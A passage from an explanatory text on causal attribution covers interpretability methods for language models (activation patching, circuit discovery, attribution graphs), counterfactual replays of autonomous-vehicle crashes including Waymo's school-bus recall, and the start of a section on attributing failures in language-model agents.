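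Every kind of delivery made in April must also appear in the March records. If a tenth of April's deliveries crossed a building site that did not exist in March, there are no March records of such deliveries to reweight. March's system might have failed on all of them or none, so the hybrid failure rate could be anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide, and each Shapley share anywhere in a range 5 points wide. If the site had existed in March but only one delivery in 1,000 crossed it, each of those deliveries would count 100 times, and a few chance successes could change the result.

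Even with a correct graph and enough overlap, the estimates can be wrong. To find the 26%, one could reweight March's deliveries, or one could fit a model m(x) of March's failure rate on each route x and apply it to April's routes. A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

estimate = average of m(x) over April's routes + average of w(x) × [y − m(x)] over March's deliveries

Here w(x) is the weight and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The second term uses the weights to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 30% of deliveries on hard routes fail, when the true rate is 50%:

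| | Model alone | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, right weights | 18% | 8 points | 26% |
| Right model, wrong weights | 26% | 0 points | 26% |
| Wrong model, hard routes weighted 1.5 instead of 2 | 18% | 6 points | 24% |

The estimate is right if either ingredient is right. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) extends this protection to systems with several mechanisms, and its estimates can be used to calculate Shapley values. It assumes that one known graph holds for both periods. No such correction can supply the missing weather records or show how March's system would have handled the building site.

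A company that has kept the old software can avoid much of this by randomly assigning each of April's deliveries to one of the two versions. If the rain caused the change, both versions will fail about 30% of the time.

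## Interventions on concepts and internal components of a model

Researchers can rerun a neural network's calculation with only one thing changed, so they can measure the effect on each input as well as the average effect. A company needs random assignment because it cannot repeat a delivery under the same conditions. In a neural network, researchers may change a concept expressed in the input, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, or the output of a component inside the network.

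### The effect of a concept on one text

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. One review complains about a rude waiter. How much did the bad service affect the prediction? Deleting the word "rude" would test one word, but a review can describe bad service in many ways. The right comparison is with the review that the same customer would have written after the same meal with a polite waiter. Write x for the original text, x′ for the counterfactual text and f for the model. Then

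effect on this text = f(x′) − f(x)

average effect = mean of f(x′) − f(x) over many texts

Running the model on x′ is easy. The difficulty is that nobody wrote x′.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to write it. Starting from 2,299 real reviews, workers edited the food, service, ambiance or noise to be good, bad or unmentioned, and tried to leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts in all, and five people rated each one. The researchers then compared the effects on these ratings with the effects on BERT, an early language model that they had trained to predict them:

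| Change from bad to good | Human ratings, in stars | BERT's predictions, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT got the order right but overreacted to service and ambiance.

Explanation methods try to estimate such effects without the edited text. Abraham and colleagues compared six of these methods with a crude baseline. The baseline finds another customer's review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and uses the model's prediction for that review. No method beat the baseline overall, and only two matched it on any measure.

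A worker's edit is still a guess at what the customer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guess by using texts with fictional authors. A structural causal model sets the facts about a job applicant, nurse or patient, and GPT-4o turns them into a text, using a given template and persona and no random sampling. The researchers then change one fact, keep the background factors the same, including the template and persona, recalculate the facts that depend on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore also change the education described in the personal statement.

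They scored methods by the error in their estimated effects and by how often they put two effects in the right order:

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, as judged by a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
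| Erase the concept from the model's internal activity (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Guessing the order at random would score about 0.5. On CEBaB, rewriting a text with a language model had worked better than finding a similar text. CEBaB used human edits as its standard, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors. The new standard is exact only within an invented world. Even the best method was much better at explaining DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on this data, than at explaining GPT-4o, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.48.

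### Effects that cancel

Effects on individual texts can cancel out when averaged, as they did at the company that was biased against young women and older men. Averaging the absolute values of the effects avoids this.

Toker and colleagues measure how sensitive a model is to a concept by the size of the concept's effects. GPT-4o reacted less to applicants' race, gender and age than the equations warranted, which the researchers attribute to training after the model's initial development. But when it predicted violence against nurses, it reacted more to race than the equations warranted (0.72 against 0.48). To rank concepts by importance, the researchers average the effects over texts before dropping the signs, so a concept whose positive and negative effects cancel would rank last even if it changed every prediction.

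Removing parts of a prompt can also check a model's account of what affects its answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which a model picks which of three parts of a prompt most affects its answer. Each part is then removed in turn to count how many of five sampled answers change. In one example, the prompt asks how long two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle and tells the model to give too small an answer. The model did not follow that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, all five times. When the number of pieces and the people's speeds were removed, it still answered one hour four times out of five. With only five samples, a part whose removal changes 20% of answers would appear to have no effect about a third of the time.

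### Copying an activation between two runs

Language models are built from two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information at each token. A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. Activation patching measures what one component contributes by copying its activation from one run into another. Take the prompts "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one:

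1. Run the first prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the second prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the second prompt. Let all later components recalculate.

Write Y for the output of interest, here the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one, and M(x) for the component's activation on prompt x. The component's effect is

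Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The first term comes from step 3 and the second from step 1. If Y falls from 80 to 50 points, the component carried information about whether the subject was singular. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this effect is exact for a given pair of prompts.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two directions of copying. Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the component's original activation was necessary for the answer. Copying from the first into the second tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. The results can differ, much as they did for the robot with two faults. Suppose two components carry the information:

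| | Answer requires both components | Either component is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt one in the first run | Answer lost | Answer unchanged |
| Restore one in the second run | Answer not restored | Answer restored |

Researchers who only disrupt components one at a time will therefore miss any that have a backup.

A component can also help on one prompt and do harm on another. Imagine one that encodes whether the noun nearest the verb is singular. It adds 20 points to Y if that noun is singular and subtracts 20 if it is plural, while the rest of the model contributes 60:

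| Prompt | Y before | Activation copied from | Y after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book near the lamp | 80 | The book near the lamps | 40 | −40 |
| The book near the lamps | 40 | The book near the lamp | 80 | +40 |

If a component has equal and opposite effects on two prompts, its average effect is 0 even though it matters on both. Standard searches for important components average each component's scores over prompts and keep the components whose averages are furthest from zero, so they would discard this one. Averaging the absolute values would keep it. Patching measures the effect on each prompt before any averaging, so researchers can also report how the effects vary.

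### How much the effects vary

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, such a connection would have the opposite effect on only about 2% of prompts. Because exact calculation is slow, researchers usually estimate effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. With one common estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect, so part of the variation that researchers report comes from their methods.

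Researchers usually combine the most important components and connections into a circuit, which is supposed to explain how the model performs a task. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is at least 80% over 100 or more samples.

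The circuit found for a task also depends on how the prompt is worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about singular and plural verbs. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the circuits of one group and those of the other. In one case, a circuit that made plural verbs more likely on one prompt made singular verbs more likely when patched on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

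Two different circuits may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, but they generally worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

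A better test than overlap is therefore whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in which box. A circuit found from questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

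A circuit can score well on a whole dataset by combining several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box task, the search returned one circuit that reproduced 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. The circuit found for each task separately failed almost entirely on the other task. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also found groups of prompts within the single task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The internal signals used to identify Mary differed between groups.

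The result also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for individual prompts from six tasks and measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task. The median share was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for single neurons. But the whole components recurred largely because every task needed them. With the paper's main method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but had few neurons in common across prompts.

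Even a good circuit can score badly on one prompt if the whole model's effect is small, because the usual score divides the circuit's effect by the model's. If the model shifts Y by 1 point and the circuit shifts it by 3, the error is 200%, although the gap is only 2 points. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme errors on single prompts came from small model effects.

### Attribution graphs

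Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out to explain one output at a time. They gave a model made by Anthropic, their employer, the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". An attribution graph shows how parts of the prompt led to this output. The researchers build one as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It uses "features", few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.
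2. Run the prompt through the model and fix each attention head's pattern, which determines the tokens it takes information from.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation differs from the original.
4. Calculate the direct contribution of each feature to each later one, which is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

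In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for writing D, A and G, which together promote "DAG".

With its error terms, the substitute model reproduces the original's output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so the exact match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Similarly, the two equations for the braking car both fitted its 18-metre stop exactly but disagreed about what would have happened at a lower speed. Without the error terms, a substitute model using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

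Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations. An intervention can confirm a step shown in the graph, but the graph also leaves steps out. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method holds fixed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the method for use on other models, says the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

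A graph for one prompt does not show how the model handles others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also studied the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They worked out how the model adds small numbers, but elsewhere the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because they include connections that interfere with one another. Attention is another obstacle, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains in applying the method to an image generator. Connections that run through attention depend on the prompt, while those that run only through MLP blocks are the same for every input. Li and Subramani's preliminary results suggest that circuits made of features are not both as consistent as circuits made of whole components and as specific as circuits made of neurons.

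Comparing many attribution graphs could help, but people have to group and label the features in each one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this with GPT-5 mini, and has so far tested it on one model and a limited set of tasks. A pattern found this way would still need testing on new prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a good example, Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether language models plan rhymes. They count a model as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and this representation affects the word it writes.

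### Activations that the model would never produce

Patching can combine two ordinary activations into an abnormal one. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and on every real prompt they form a point within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying only the first number from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce an activation outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports abnormal activations in practice with three common types of intervention, and cites experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

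Such an activation can produce a misleading result. Suppose a later unit switches on only when both numbers exceed 0.9. No point in the circle meets this condition, so the unit never switches on for a real prompt, but it does at (1, 1). If the unit happens to produce the output the researchers predicted, they will think they have confirmed their account of how the model normally works. The unit might instead change the model's behaviour in a way their test does not measure.

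Grant and colleagues reply that many abnormal activations are harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers, adding 0.5 to one and subtracting 0.5 from the other does not change that layer's output, even if the result is outside the circle. Whether an abnormal activation matters also depends on the claim, because one that leaves the final output unchanged may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

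Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty for abnormal activations while learning which part of an activation to replace. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without reducing the interventions' accuracy. On artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also made interventions work better in unfamiliar cases. They call this a first step because the penalty reduces all departures from the normal range without identifying the harmful ones.

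An engineer who only wants to suppress a behaviour can use an abnormal activation if it works on the prompts that matter. But claiming that a component normally causes the behaviour requires evidence that the effect also occurs with activations that real prompts produce.

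## Autonomous vehicles: one crash and a recurring fault

After a crash, engineers can rerun the car's software, but they have to simulate the road, the parked cars and the other people. If they change something to test whether the crash would still have happened, the result is only as reliable as the simulation of everything that the change would have affected.

### Replaying a crash

Engineers replay a crash by reconstructing the scene from the car's logs, changing one detail, such as the position of a parked van, and running the software in the altered scene. These are Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. If the simulation has no randomness, the replay gives a yes or no answer to whether the car would still have crashed. The engineers should run the unaltered scene first, because a reconstruction that does not reproduce the crash cannot show what would have prevented it.

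Other road users make this harder. Suppose a robotaxi pulls out in front of a van, and the van swerves and hits a parked car. Would the crash have happened if the robotaxi had waited? There are two things to vary, what the robotaxi does and how the van responds:

| | Van swerves, as it did | Van drives straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi pulls out | Van hits the parked car | Van hits the robotaxi |
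| Robotaxi waits | Van hits the parked car | No crash |

In the easiest replay, the engineers make the robotaxi wait but move the van along its recorded path. The van then swerves around an empty space and hits the parked car, so the engineers wrongly conclude that waiting would have made no difference. If the robotaxi had waited, the van's driver would have gone straight on without crashing. To find this out, the engineers need a model of the van's driver as well as the recording.

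### Effects that pass through other drivers

Even with such a model, someone may want to know how much of an action's effect came from other people's reactions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect of one action in a recorded sequence into two parts. Let Y be 1 if there is no crash and 0 if there is one. The total effect of waiting is

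total = Y(robotaxi waits) − Y(what happened) = 1 − 0 = 1

To calculate the part of the effect that passes through the agents, we keep the robotaxi pulling out but have everyone afterwards act as they would have if it had waited. The van then drives straight into the robotaxi, so there is still a crash and this part is 0. To calculate the part that passes through the physical situation, we might have the robotaxi wait but everyone afterwards act as they really did. The van then hits the parked car, so this part is also 0, and the two parts do not add up to 1.

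Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the second part from the other end:

total = [Y(pulls out, others act as if it had waited) − Y(what happened)] + [Y(waits) − Y(pulls out, others act as if it had waited)]

The middle terms cancel, as they did when we split a gap between groups. The whole effect is now attributed to the physical situation, because the robotaxi would no longer have been in the van's way. If we started with the physical situation instead, the whole effect would be attributed to the van's driver. A lawyer who used such a split to argue about fault would have to justify the order they chose.

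In the main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated sepsis patient, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37 come from the later decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made, and about 45 from the change in the patient's condition. The method uses Shapley values to divide the 37 points between the clinician and the AI.

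Like the counterfactuals for language models, these figures depend on an assumption about random draws that cannot be checked against records of behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients and in a grid world where a language model directs two other agents. Applying it to traffic would also require a believable model of every nearby driver and pedestrian.

### Which obstacles caused the crash?

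This difficulty disappears if nothing but the car moves. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with fixed obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and ask which obstacles were responsible for a crash. In one example there are six, and the car hits obstacle 6:

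| Obstacles on the track | Does the car still hit obstacle 6? |
|---|---|
| All six | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but would not if any of them were left out. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are one such set, and 1, 5 and 6 are another. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full track prevents the crash, when removing only part of the set would not. Obstacles 1 and 3 are such a set. Removing either one alone leaves the crash as it was, so they resemble the robot's two faults when either was enough to stop it. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits.

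An engineer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest to get more examples of the failure, or look at obstacles 1 and 3 to learn what would have prevented it. The engineer has to simulate each removal, because an extra obstacle can divert the car from a crash as well as cause one. If extra obstacles could only make a crash more likely, the engineer could find the necessary sets from the full list of sufficient sets by picking at least one obstacle to remove from each.

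With 18 movable obstacles there are 262,144 possible sets to remove. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by using the degree of responsibility:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, 50 times in the main experiments, and rerun the car each time.
2. Keep the sets that changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also did.
3. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it, or 0 if there is none.
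4. Remove obstacles from the full track in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
5. Put back any that turn out not to matter.

The search always finds an answer unless the track itself causes the crash, because in the worst case it removes everything. The scores affect only how long it takes. Yaacov and colleagues compared it with trying all sets in order of size, using two driving simulators, 15 kinds of track and 100 crashes on each. Their search used fewer simulation runs in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied widely. With 19 obstacles, it cut the number of runs from 286 to 110 on one track in the simpler simulator, LiteRacer, but only from 340 to 324 on a curve in the more realistic one, MetaDrive.

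They then used the necessary sets to produce counterfactual explanations, which are scenes close to the original in which the car avoids the crash. The method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary sets and the rest to move the obstacles in those sets, leaving the others in place. They compared it with two other methods. DeCaF learns from earlier simulations which scenes end in failure and uses this to look for a nearby scene that doesn't. The other method moves obstacles at random. Each method had 400 runs per crash.

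In LiteRacer, both the new method and random search always found a scene without the crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive no method always succeeded, but the new one had the highest success rate on every track. Its scenes were also closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of 75 settings. Here are the average distances on three tracks with 19 obstacles, for crashes where all three methods succeeded:

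| Track | New method | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, short and narrow, sine-wave shape | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| LiteRacer, short and wide, with lane shifts | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Random search's perfect record in LiteRacer suggests that avoiding those crashes was easy, and that the difficulty was doing it with a small change. The definition of a changed outcome is also loose. If removing obstacles 1 and 3 made the car hit obstacle 2, the pair would still count as a necessary explanation, because the crash would be different. And the method changes only the car's surroundings. A company cannot remove parked cars from every street, so it still has to find out why the software could not cope with them.

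### Would an attentive driver have hit the child?

A counterfactual explanation of a crash can change the driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in stopped traffic and run across the street from in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also reports that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

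Waymo did not name the model or give its settings, but simple mechanics shows what such a claim depends on. Suppose a driver approaches at speed v, the child comes into view at a distance d, the driver starts to brake after a delay t, and the brakes slow the car at a rate b. Then

(impact speed)² = v² − 2b(d − vt)

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time. If vt is more than d, the car reaches the child before it brakes. With d = 7 metres and b = 8 metres per second per second, which are invented values, the formula gives

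| Approach speed | Delay before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.75 seconds | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 1 second | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.75 seconds | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.75 seconds | No impact |

The first two rows match Waymo's figures. With these values, the car's whole advantage over the human comes from braking a quarter of a second sooner. A human who took a full second to react would not have braked before the impact. But a human who braked a quarter of a second later than the car would still have stopped more than a metre short if they had approached at 12 mph.

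So the claim depends heavily on what "the same situation" includes. If it includes the speed of 17 mph, the comparison tests reactions but not whether that speed was cautious enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for those conditions, and whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits around schools.

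The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, is examining the same crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the 17 mph speed. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause, and its account contains no judgment on Waymo's comparison with a human driver.

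Some of the inputs are easier to check than others:

| Input | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The car's speed and braking | The car's logs, and video from the car and the school |
| When the child came into view | The same video |
| How quickly an attentive person brakes | The model, its settings and the human data behind it |
| How fast a careful person would have approached | No recording can settle this, because it depends on the standard of care |

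The NTSB already has the video. Outsiders could reproduce the 14 mph figure only if Waymo released the model and the reconstruction. Even if that figure is right, it answers only one question about this crash, which is how fast an attentive driver who approached at the same speed would have been going when they hit the girl. By Waymo's account, replacing the software with such a driver would not have prevented the collision.

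### Crash rates of whole fleets

The modelled driver never looks away from the road. Crash-rate comparisons use ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones, so a fleet could have a lower crash rate than the average driver but a higher one than an attentive driver.

The comparison is a pattern question, and nobody assigns trips at random to robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose robotaxis drive only in the city, while people do most of their driving on freeways, where crashes are rarer:

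| | Share of human miles | Human crashes per million miles | Share of robotaxi miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 40% | 4 | 100% | 3 |
| Freeways | 60% | 1 | 0% | – |
| All roads | 100% | 2.2 | 100% | 3 |

Overall, the robotaxis crash 36% more often per mile than human drivers, but 25% less often on the same streets. If a company kept its cars off the road in bad weather, the comparison would be biased in its favour. An analyst can correct for such differences by weighting the human miles to match the robotaxi miles' mix of roads, hours and weather, but only if someone has recorded those conditions.

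Crashes may also be recorded differently. A robotaxi's sensors may register every scraped bumper, while human drivers may leave without reporting one. If people reported only half of their crashes in the city, the recorded human rate there would be 2 per million miles, and the safer robotaxis would appear to crash 50% more often. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by counting only serious crashes, which rarely go unrecorded, but there are few of them. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one.

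Autonomous vehicles with a low crash rate can still have a fault that human drivers do not have. If the fault has not yet caused a collision, the crash rate will not reflect it.

### School buses and a remedy that did not end the incidents

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stay behind a stopped school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arms are out. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports of one incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

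Waymo gave its explanation of the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its software had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of its way.

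On this account, the cars would have behaved properly if either the older features or the new predictions had been absent, just as the robot failed only with both a dirty camera and an outdated map. Waymo blamed the August release because that was what had changed, but it did not have to undo that change. Its remedy stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus.

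The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed the remedy on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

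That sounds like proof that the remedy failed, but it is a count, and the two periods differ greatly in length. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy, while almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 8 school weeks before the remedy and 30 in 32 school weeks after it:

| When the 30 later incidents occurred | Incidents per week before | Incidents per week after |
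|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 32 weeks | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| All in the first 12 weeks | 2.5 | 2.5, then 0 |

In both rows, 60% of the incidents came after the remedy. In the first row, the weekly rate fell by more than 60%. In the second, the November remedy had no effect, and the decline came from something that happened about three months later. If the fleet or its mileage grew, the rate per mile would have fallen further than the table suggests. Telling these cases apart requires the dates, the number of incidents and how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

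The public cannot do this calculation because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The article also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If this is right, it fits the second row better than the first, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the period includes the summer holidays, and a passing leads to a citation only if a camera or witness records it and someone follows up.

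Even a correct rate would not reveal whether Waymo had found the right cause. Write f for the fraction of the earlier incidents attributable to the supposed cause, and e for the share of those that the remedy prevents. If nothing else has changed, then

rate after / rate before = 1 − f × e

Suppose 40% of the original rate remains. There are several ways to get there:

| Supposed cause's share of incidents (f) | Share of those that the remedy prevents (e) | What is left to do |
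|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | Improve the remedy |
| 60% | 100% | Find the other causes |
| 80% | 75% | Both |

The fault's persistence therefore rules out only the possibility that the supposed cause was the sole cause and the remedy eliminated it. Even if the fault had disappeared, that would not prove Waymo's diagnosis right, because the same update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Because the update was installed gradually, comparing updated cars with those not yet updated could have served as a small trial of the whole update. But at 12 citations in about seven weeks, only about three would be expected during the twelve days of installation, which is far too few for a comparison.

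One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the remedy was complete. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus picking up students, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

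The wrong answer was probably a "but for" cause of this incident, since a car that asks such a question would presumably have stayed where it was after a "Yes". The NTSB's preliminary account of the incident does not include the fault in the recall report. But one incident cannot show how common wrong answers are. The remedy could still have worked perfectly on the original fault or failed in most of the other cases.

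Replays could distinguish between these possibilities. For each incident after the remedy, Waymo could rerun the encounter with the assistant's answer corrected, with the features for clearing the way switched off, or with the predictions from before August. If correcting the answer kept the car in place in most cases, the company should work on its remote assistance. Each replay would help explain one incident, and counting the results would help explain why the pattern persists, provided that the replays covered every incident or a random sample.

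Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, four before the Waymo car did and one who had been behind it. The fifth might have stayed put if the Waymo car had not moved, in which case the assistant's answer caused two violations. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has expressed confidence that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The five drivers are not enough to test that claim, because footage of drivers who pass, like a set of failure reports, leaves out those who stopped. Even a comparison that favoured Waymo would not show that the remedy had worked, since its cars could have passed buses less often than people do before the remedy as well.

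Few people outside Waymo can check any of this. In December 2025, NHTSA formally asked Waymo for information about the scope of the problem and similar incidents (NHTSA, 2025). The NTSB can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot enforce them. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that the board's main contribution will be to give the whole industry lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

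Waymo could prevent the incidents without first explaining them. Austin's school district counted 23 by late January and found that they had continued after the recall, a spokesperson told Education Week (2026). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Waymo took a similar step with another fault in 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that after 13 such incidents, the company restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the root cause. A car that stays away from school buses cannot pass one illegally, whether the fault lies in its predictions, its priorities or a remote assistant's answer. The absence of incidents during such a pause would therefore not show which of these was at fault.

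## Language-model agents: one failed run and recurring failures

At each step of a run, a language-model agent writes some reasoning, takes an action, such as searching the web or issuing a refund, and reads the result. When the agent's environment is also software, as it often is, engineers can replay a failed run by restoring it to an earlier point and continuing from there, with or without a change. The model usually makes new random draws each time, so engineers need many continuations to estimate how often a change would have helped.

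### The decisive step

The task in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, is to identify which agent in a team caused a failure, and at which step. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the benchmark's definition of the decisive step as a counterfactual. The decisive step is the earliest step t for which the run would succeed if everything before t stayed the same, the action at t were corrected, and the run continued from there.

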